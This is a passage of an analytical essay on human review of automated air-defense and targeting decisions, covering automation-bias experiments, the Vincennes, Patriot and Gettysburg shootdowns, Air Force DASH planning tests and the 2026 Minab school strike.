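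If c falls to 0.2, as it may when a hurried person relies on the machine's judgment, the first threshold rises from 2.9 to about 8.8, while the second stays at 88. Consent prevents more wrongful engagements than a veto only because the weapon holds fire when nobody answers, so a careless reviewer does not weaken the case for consent. But the table also shows that requiring consent means missing half of the hostile targets.

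Forces rarely know q in combat, and it can change within hours. If only 10 percent of contacts were hostile, the same machine would be wrong about 48 percent of the targets it flagged, and requiring consent would be better than allowing a veto at any K above about 1.1. For a carrier group, the share of hostile contacts might fall toward that level when its jets return after a strike.

Combat records contain too few cases to settle the matter. CNAS reports that the two Patriot shootdowns were among 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, or 18 percent. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent, which would put the consent threshold anywhere between 0.9 and 43. The 18 percent figure is also not quite q, because it leaves out any flagged targets on which the crews held fire.

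Review may also lower the chance of a hit, because an interceptor that launches later may have no time for a second attempt. Suppose the countdown lets an additional share h of hostile targets escape. A human veto is then better than no human involvement only if qcK exceeds (1 − q)[w + h/(1 − d)]. The result depends on d again because the delay affects every target, but only timely answers bring a benefit. With h at 0.05, half of the answers late and c back at 0.6, the first threshold rises from 2.9 to about 18.

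The best settings for the machine also depend on the person checking it. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of alarms that a person double-checks, finds that the usual practice of tuning an alarm for its own best performance does not give the best performance for the pair. This is a reason to choose the machine's threshold for labeling something hostile together with the rule for reviewing those labels.

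The model also treats each target separately, but a software fault can repeat across many weapons. CNAS argues that different people rarely make the same mistake in the same way, and that Patriot crews could stop their systems once something had clearly gone wrong. The formulas omit the value of being able to stop further shots, even when the first error can't be undone.

In the worked example, a commander who sets a veto acts as if a wrongful engagement were between 2.9 and 88 times as bad as a missed target, whether or not anybody has discussed the number. The model can show such consequences of choosing a rule even if, as some hold, nobody can put a value on K for moral or legal reasons.

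### When authority should change hands

Civil aviation pilots face an irreversible decision that allows even less time than most of those at sea. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot has to continue or abort. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it, because by then the aircraft may be unable to stop on the runway. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to slow down. Inagaki notes that aircraft run off the runway every year after wrongly aborted take-offs.

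Inagaki's probability model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for different losses from wrong and late decisions. He calculates the expected loss once an alert has sounded and proves that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should have it depends on the circumstances.

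Lateness matters in his result because he compares the person's authority directly with the machine's. It also matters in the weapons model if a force allows only two options, requiring a person's consent or leaving the person out. At K = 20 in the worked example, requiring consent is better as long as fewer than about 13 percent of answers are late. Calfee and Rowe's cautious decision-maker would need about 26 seconds to keep late answers below that share. With less time, giving the machine authority would have a lower expected cost than requiring consent, though a veto would do better than either.

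Inagaki also considered whether the pilot could stay in charge if the display were clearer. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to translate it under pressure. He proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In later experiments with two colleagues, shifting authority between pilot and computer led to more accurate decisions than better displays alone.

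The take-off decision is easier than a weapons decision in two respects. No opponent is trying to make a healthy engine look broken, and pilots know V1 before they start rolling, whereas a ship's crew may learn how much time they had only after the missile has arrived.

### A machine that holds the last seconds

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is designed so that the computer can take control in the final seconds before a crash. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes how it works on combat aircraft. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so aggressively, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the avoidance maneuver.

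This is a veto rule, and Inagaki places it at level 6. It suits a pilot who has lost consciousness or is looking elsewhere, because a system that waited for consent would fail in the cases it was built for. The pilot overrides it by flying the maneuver that removes the danger, so an override seldom causes the crash the system was meant to prevent. That puts w close to zero, and letting the pilot override adds little risk.

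In airliners, by contrast, the pilots fly the maneuver to avoid another aircraft. The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructs them to climb or descend, and they should respond within five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after both crews descended, although TCAS had instructed one of them to climb. The two aircraft's systems had coordinated their instructions, which could work only if both crews followed them.

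A protective maneuver differs from a lethal engagement mainly in the consequences of a false alarm. An unnecessary pull-up usually disturbs the flight for a few seconds and may make the pilot miss an attack run, but the pilot can then resume the mission. In the model, K is far below 1 because the opposite error, failing to pull up when needed, results in a crash. The pilot and crew also bear most of the risk from either error, and they know about the system before they take off. A wrongful engagement can kill people who never accepted the risk and cannot override the system.

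Ship defense falls between these cases. Automatic fire resembles an automatic pull-up when the target is a missile, because shooting it down protects the crew and a missile has no one aboard. The comparison fails if the target is misidentified, as when the Gettysburg's crew mistook an aircraft with two people aboard for a missile and fired at it.

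## How people act on a machine's advice within seconds

A person who reviews a machine's target in time can prevent a wrongful engagement only if they recognize the machine's error. The share of wrong targets that a timely reviewer stops, called c in the formulas for veto and consent, falls when the reviewer has less time to look or trusts the machine more than its record justifies.

### What watching a machine does to judgment

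Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, against other evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a shot at an airliner that the software has labeled hostile. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

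Relying on a good machine is sensible. A crew is biased only when it relies on its software more than the software's accuracy justifies, and high accuracy encourages this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Crews rarely see a good system fail, so they get little practice at noticing its failures.

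Monitoring a machine also reduces people's situation awareness, their knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator who tracks aircraft by hand builds this knowledge while doing the work, but one who watches a machine track them has to build it when the alert sounds, and may have ten seconds to do so. Someone who supervises many drones has to do this again for each one that needs a decision.

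Attention also fades during a long watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A sailor on watch in the Red Sea might wait far longer than half an hour for a real missile.

Tired people may also misjudge how much they know. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* examined undersea threat detection with software that points out possible targets. When participants were alert, the software did not improve their detection or classification. Their detection with the software did not get worse as they tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. An officer who asks a tired operator how sure they are may therefore get a misleading answer.

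### Why less time means more errors

Psychologists often describe a quick decision as an accumulation of evidence. Each time a person glances at a radar track, "hostile" or "friendly" seems a little more likely. Single glances are unreliable, so the balance moves back and forth until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. With a lower threshold, people answer faster but make more mistakes. Time pressure may lower the threshold, according to *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, a review of human factors in time-critical teams (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026).

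A simple version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a person starts with no opinion and decides when the odds reach T to 1. The share of wrong answers is then 1/(T + 1), and the average time to answer is proportional to

ln T × (T − 1)/(T + 1)

A machine's advice gives one answer a head start. Suppose the machine wrongly calls a friendly aircraft hostile, and the person treats this advice as evidence worth m to 1. As long as m is no greater than T, the chance that the person also calls the aircraft hostile is

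(m − 1/T)/(T − 1/T)

The next table uses two invented numbers, an average of 20 seconds to reach odds of 19 to 1 and a value of 3 for m.

| Threshold | Average time without advice | Wrong answers without advice | Friendly aircraft called hostile after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 34 s | 1% | 3% |
| 19 to 1 | 20 s | 5% | 16% |
| 9 to 1 | 13 s | 10% | 33% |
| 3 to 1 | 4 s | 25% | 100% |

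In the last row, the advice alone is enough to reach the threshold, so the person approves the shot without weighing any other evidence. Their trust in the machine is the same in every row, but c, the share of these errors they catch, falls from 97 percent to zero because they have less time. Real people will not follow the formula this neatly, but it suggests why a review that works well in 20 seconds may be useless in 4.

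Lowering the threshold can still be the right choice, because a captain who has 4 seconds to decide and insists on odds of 19 to 1 will usually answer too late.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants first decided by themselves whether the faces matched and then saw an automated system's answer. They relied more on the system under greater time pressure.

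Stress adds problems that the model leaves out. Neerincx and colleagues report that it can narrow attention, impair memory and strengthen commitment to a first choice, and that it can begin before the time pressure does, as people anticipate it. They also note that experts often develop rules of thumb that work well under pressure. An experienced crew may therefore lose less accuracy than a new one, as long as the situation resembles those in which it learned its rules.

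### Experiments on friend and foe

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, approximated the decision to kill with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in a row for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times without learning which answers were right.

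| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
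| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed 67.9 percent of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed by text. People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the laboratory, those who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept them. The accumulation model predicts this, because the same advice outweighs weak evidence more easily than strong evidence.

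Holbrook and colleagues call the behavior overtrust and suggest that participants could have noticed something was wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But 12 trials give little basis for that judgment. If a robot were right 90 percent of the time and its errors were unrelated to the participant's, it would still disagree with a person who is right 72 percent of the time in about a third of trials. For roughly one participant in six, it would disagree in at least 6 of the 12. The experiment is better evidence that people defer to a machine of unknown quality than that they ignore clear signs of a bad one. It also set no deadline for the decision, although the images passed quickly.

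Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's. After most answers, participants saw a recommendation that they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer.

Participants changed their first answer after the machine's recommendation 23 percent of the time. This figure includes cases in which the recommendation matched the first answer. If hardly anyone changed an answer in those cases, as in the drone experiments, people changed their answers in about 46 percent of disagreements. Many had good reason to, since the average participant identified only 2.65 aircraft correctly in five practice rounds, which is barely better than guessing.

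Horowitz and Kahn estimate that participants with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after its advice most often, 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3 percentage points. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the difficulty settings varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden.

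In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgments, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot prove it, since people who choose a military career may differ in other ways. The cadets were also volunteers who made up fewer than half of the 529 the course director invited, and few would have had a serving officer's experience.

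Experience with a task seems to help people resist wrong advice, but medical evidence suggests that it does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 later suggestions wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate, but the very experienced readers still followed many of them.

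People may be more skeptical when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people's explanations are weak evidence of what they would do with ten seconds to decide. Air-defense crews also face a factual question. They usually agree that they should shoot down missiles and spare friendly jets, but they need to know which one they are looking at.

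Across these experiments, people deferred most when they were unsure of their own judgment. None tested serving air-defense crews working under a hard deadline with a machine that was sometimes wrong. The best evidence for that situation comes from accidents.

### A correct display and a wrong classification

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from recordings of the ship's Aegis system. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a type of identification code that both civil and military aircraft use.

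A sailor reported a different, military code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The team then treated the airliner as an F-14, and crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged the warning but later fired.

According to the inquiry, the captain made his decision about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. That is roughly 15 times the longest window that the captain of the USS Mason described in the Red Sea. The inquiry suggested that stress and fixation had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment". It also concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on information from his combat system.

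Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry supports the narrower claim that the system had the altitude and code right, but people still had to work out what they meant. The large screens in the combat center did not show altitude, so crew members had to compare successive numbers on smaller displays to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

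In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado when its crew accepted the software's wrong classification of the aircraft. The British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace.

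The board also criticized the crew's Army training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A 2005 US Defense Science Board review similarly described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software.

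In the other Patriot shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, the crew also believed a false display, although the operator may not have meant to fire. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to several simultaneous failures. They say an error in an automated aid started the failures, and an organizational habit of defaulting to automatic settings made them worse.

The Vincennes crew might have spared Flight 655 if it had trusted its machine more, but the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if it had trusted its machine less. A commander therefore cannot prevent both accidents by telling all crews to trust their systems more, or to trust them less. In the accumulation model, both crews started closer to deciding "hostile", the Vincennes crew because of a colleague's mistaken report and the Patriot crew because of its software. The model does not include the Vincennes crew's misreading of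 later evidence. More time would probably have helped the Patriot crew, but it might not have helped the Vincennes crew, which kept seeing a descent on a display that showed a climb.

### When the machine is silent

The Gettysburg's systems tracked the two returning jets as "unknown", so the crew had no clear machine verdict to accept or reject and had to judge for themselves what the jets were. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators found that people up and down the chain of command had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. *Five minutes of chaos* quotes their finding of an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and the identification system were working properly.

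An invented example shows why that belief was dangerous. Suppose that 10 percent of the aircraft approaching a ship are hostile, that hostile aircraft never return a friendly code, and that a working identification system displays a code for 98 percent of friendly aircraft. If the system is working and no code appears, the chance that an aircraft is hostile rises from 10 to about 85 percent. If the system is broken and shows no codes at all, the chance remains 10 percent. The operator sees the same blank space in both cases, so the right decision depends on knowing whether the system works.

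The crew also had evidence that did not depend on the broken equipment. The captain knew that commanders had sent strike jets to hunt drones, and *Five minutes of chaos* reports that he had called his superiors with concerns about it. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information.

The two shots came within about a minute, but the investigators said that sailors on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident and failed to back one another up, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. "Physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the sailors in the cruiser's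 combat center to understand what was happening.

Friendly fire also destroyed three American F-15E jets over Kuwait on March 2, 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks and that all six crew members survived, but it does not explain the mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet, so the decision may have been a pilot's. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) noted in September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. Whether anyone in Kuwait deferred to a machine is therefore not yet known.

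### Which remedies survive a window of seconds

Unlike most other remedies, training takes no time during the decision. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt tested training about automation bias in a simulated flying task. It reduced errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. Such training might therefore have helped the Patriot crew more than the Gettysburg's crew, who were misled by a missing signal.

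In the accumulation model, training of this kind lowers m, the weight people give to the advice. If m falls from 3 to 2, the share of friendly aircraft that people call hostile after wrong advice drops from 33 to 21 percent at the 9-to-1 threshold and from 100 to 63 percent at the 3-to-1 threshold. But people who give the machine's advice less weight also take longer to act when it is right. Training should therefore teach crews when the machine tends to fail, for example how it classifies a friendly jet whose identification equipment is broken. The Navy has begun 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg shootdown, according to The War Zone, but the officials it quotes gave no results.

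Warning people that a machine can make mistakes seems to have little effect by itself. The robot in the drone experiments warned people that it could be wrong, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. In the nine-country survey, some participants read that the algorithm had undergone "extensive testing and training", and others read that it was still being tested. The first description raised switching by less than 2 percentage points compared with the second.

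There is stronger evidence for an uncertainty display that changes with the situation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a flight simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates on the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. A crew could read a simple signal like this within seconds, but it would help only if the displayed confidence fell when the machine's information became unreliable. The Gettysburg's crew would have gained more from a plain notice that the identification system was down.

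Asking for the person's own judgment first is meant to stop the advice from shaping it. The drone, face-matching and aircraft experiments all did this, and participants still changed many answers. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether the procedure reduced deference. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overreliance, but the task was planning healthy meals. In air defense, the procedure also takes up time. If the Mason's captain spent eight seconds forming his own view before he saw the machine's, he would have one to seven seconds left to deal with a disagreement.

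A second reviewer may help less than expected. Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the automation had not flagged. According to Neerincx and colleagues, groups under time pressure tend to settle on an answer early. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg both had many people on watch when they shot down aircraft by mistake.

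How the reviewers are arranged makes a large difference, however. Under a veto rule with a 12-second window, a c of 0.6 and reviewers who need anywhere up to 20 seconds, like the "balanced" decision-makers in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, one reviewer stops 36 percent of shots at wrong targets. Adding a second reviewer who starts only after the first has approved raises this to 40 percent. If both review at the same time and either can stop the shot, they stop 59 percent, provided that their errors are independent. If the same evidence always misleads both, they stop 50 percent, and the remaining gain comes only from having two chances to answer in time. Having both review at the same time also leads to about twice as many mistaken refusals to fire on real missiles.

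Reviewers are more likely to err independently if they use different sensors or sit on different ships. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the strike group's lawyer noticed the friendly tracks minutes before anyone ordered a cease-fire. A second reviewer who has to persuade someone else to stop firing is unlikely to succeed within seconds.

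## What happens when machines speed up planning and targeting

Staffs who plan air strikes usually have hours or days to discover that a target is wrong, far longer than a ship's crew has under missile attack. Software now does much of their work in minutes. Commanders can use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. The United States chose to strike more targets in the opening days of the 2026 war with Iran.

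### From sensor data to a proposed strike

A decision support system for targeting begins by gathering data in one place. The main American one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, draws on satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg reconstruction in the Los Angeles Times. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece that cites Reuters.

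A possible target can enter a targeting system in two ways. Computer vision, software trained on large numbers of images, may detect a truck in new drone footage, in which case the software makes the identification and can get it wrong. Or the system may draw on an existing record, such as an analyst's description of a building from years earlier. A person made that identification, and it is reliable only if the record has been kept up to date. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the military's AI is currently designed mostly for unknown or moving targets.

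The software can then rank the targets and suggest how to strike them, accounting for the fuel and munitions each option needs. The resulting plan, called a course of action, sets out which aircraft or missile attacks which target, by what route and with what support. Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti describes the model's job as scanning and summarizing documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports of a larger role, in which the model suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

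People then review the proposals. Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets with weapons), lawyers and commanders have each had a turn. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources say reviewers look at each target again in the final 24 to 48 hours. If something seems odd, they can use computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. A commander can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

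All these reviewers are in the loop and can raise doubts, but they mostly judge what the earlier steps passed to them.

### The DASH experiments

In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, the US Air Force has measured how fast such software can plan. In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon against an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools took less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working without them, and were about as accurate as people.

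Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the group that ran the test, gave different figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced 3 in 16 minutes. That is about three times as many options, not 30 times as many, so the figures in the two accounts may measure different things.

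The general also said that not all the machine's options were viable. He gave the example of a tool that picks an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. A reviewer could easily miss such an error because the rest of the plan may be right.

The volume of output makes human review harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one tool's output. Nobody has to read them all, since a commander will carry out only a few, but then the software's ranking largely determines which ones a person sees.

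In September 2025, DASH 3 tested whole courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software was up to 90 percent faster than people, who typically took about 19 minutes. The human plans were viable and tactically valid 48 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the best tool.

These figures need several qualifications, many of which Colonel John Ohlund, the program's director, gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Participants also used unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew.

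The tools had human help. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the company whose tool scored 97 percent had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its algorithm could read them. Organizers added the effects of weather by hand, so the experiment did not fully test the tools on the kind of factor behind the general's example from DASH 2. The 97 percent figure also compares the best of six companies' tools with typical human performance. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the scores of the other tools or of the best human team.

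Breaking Defense contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented output) in DASH 3. The prepared data may explain part of the difference, because a tool is less likely to invent output when it works from a fixed, checked set of facts. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. According to Ohlund, none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

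Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, the plan would take a little over four hours. Cutting one step by 90 percent would save 17 minutes, or 7 percent. The real steps surely differ in length, but greatly speeding up one of them can save little time overall until the others speed up too.

Tactical validity is also a narrow standard. DASH 2 started with targets already identified, so a tool could recommend the right weapon for a building that someone had misidentified.

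### Where the saved time goes

If *R* reviewers divide *N* targets among themselves and each has *H* hours, the average review time per target is *RH*/*N* hours. Software that drafts targets faster can greatly increase *N*, but it does not change *R* or *H*.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A headquarters has 40 staff who each work ten hours a day. Thirty draft targets, spending three hours on each target, and ten review them, spending one hour on each. Together they finish 100 targets a day. Then software cuts the drafting time to three minutes per target.

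Suppose also that 1 percent of drafted targets are wrong, and that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a wrong target has a 1 − e^(−*t*/20) chance of noticing the error. The chance is 95 percent after an hour and 26 percent after six minutes.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Targets a day | Review time per target | Wrong targets approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting by hand | 10 | 100 | 60 min | 0.05 |
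| Software, one-hour reviews kept | 10 | 100 | 60 min | 0.05 |
| Software, commander orders 1,000 targets | 10 | 1,000 | 6 min | 7.4 |
| Same order, 25 drafters become reviewers | 35 | 1,000 | 21 min | 3.5 |
| 28 drafters become reviewers, one-hour reviews kept | 38 | 380 | 60 min | 0.19 |

If each review still takes an hour, faster software produces no extra strikes, because the new proposals wait in a queue. This creates pressure to shorten the reviews. If the same ten reviewers must handle 1,000 targets instead of 100, wrong approvals rise about 150-fold, because there are ten times as many wrong targets to find and hurried reviewers miss a share about 15 times as large.

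The last row shows that faster drafting need not shorten reviews. If most of the drafters moved to reviewing, the same 40 people could handle almost four times as many targets, with an hour to review each. They would approve more wrong targets in total, but only in proportion to the number of strikes.

Retraining drafters may be harder than the table suggests. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades, according to The Decoder. He said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

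The illustration is too optimistic in assuming that a reviewer with enough time will find almost any error. If the record itself is wrong, a reviewer who reads it for an hour may only become more certain of it. More time would then help only if the reviewer used it to look at something besides the record.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

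Reported death tolls differ. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) estimated nearly 200 dead, about 120 of them children. The newspaper's September article gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

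The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the school strike, so almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials, most of whom spoke to Bloomberg. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation, and the command received the results in April. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

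Satellite images are the main exception. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis which found that a wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images suggest that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.

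In 2019, officials say, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database. It dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

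NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery. NDTV adds that this imagery did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, unless the officials' pictures were less detailed or older than reported.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Staffs had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, and US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier wars, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into the system, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

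The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, writes that confidence in the military classification remained high as the target passed through several groups of reviewers. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether the command used the optional vetting process. One former intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip that step for the opening day of a campaign.

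Nobody from the command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. These teams map where civilians are, estimate how many may be present and look for less dangerous ways to strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched this program in 2022 and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Such reviews were not mandatory, but officials told Bloomberg they had become routine.

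### Bad records or hurried review

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the people who kept the records were to blame. He argued in March that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings.

The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation in September blamed a combination of the outdated intelligence, the compressed schedule, the cuts to civilian-harm teams and too much reliance on Maven. Some staff at Central Command had expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why. Such an expectation can lead to automation bias. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence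 shows its software was at fault.

The record was wrong long before there was any time pressure, and several reviews in quieter years did not correct it, which supports Albergotti's account. High confidence at every stage also suggests that reviewers had no doubts, rather than doubts they suppressed for lack of time.

But a wrong record does not explain why nobody checked it against another source before the launch. Checking 1,000 targets with an internet search would have taken about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people, if each search took five minutes (an invented figure). Even a rushed staff could have managed that if someone had been responsible for it. A ten-person civilian-harm team might have been the natural choice for the job, although the officials said it was unclear whether its checks would have raised questions about the site.

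The two explanations are compatible. The old record put the school on the list, and the schedule and the staff cuts reduced the chance that anyone would look beyond that record. The evidence for the bad record is stronger, because published images confirm that the site had changed, while the account of the hurried review still rests on unnamed officials' descriptions of an unpublished report.

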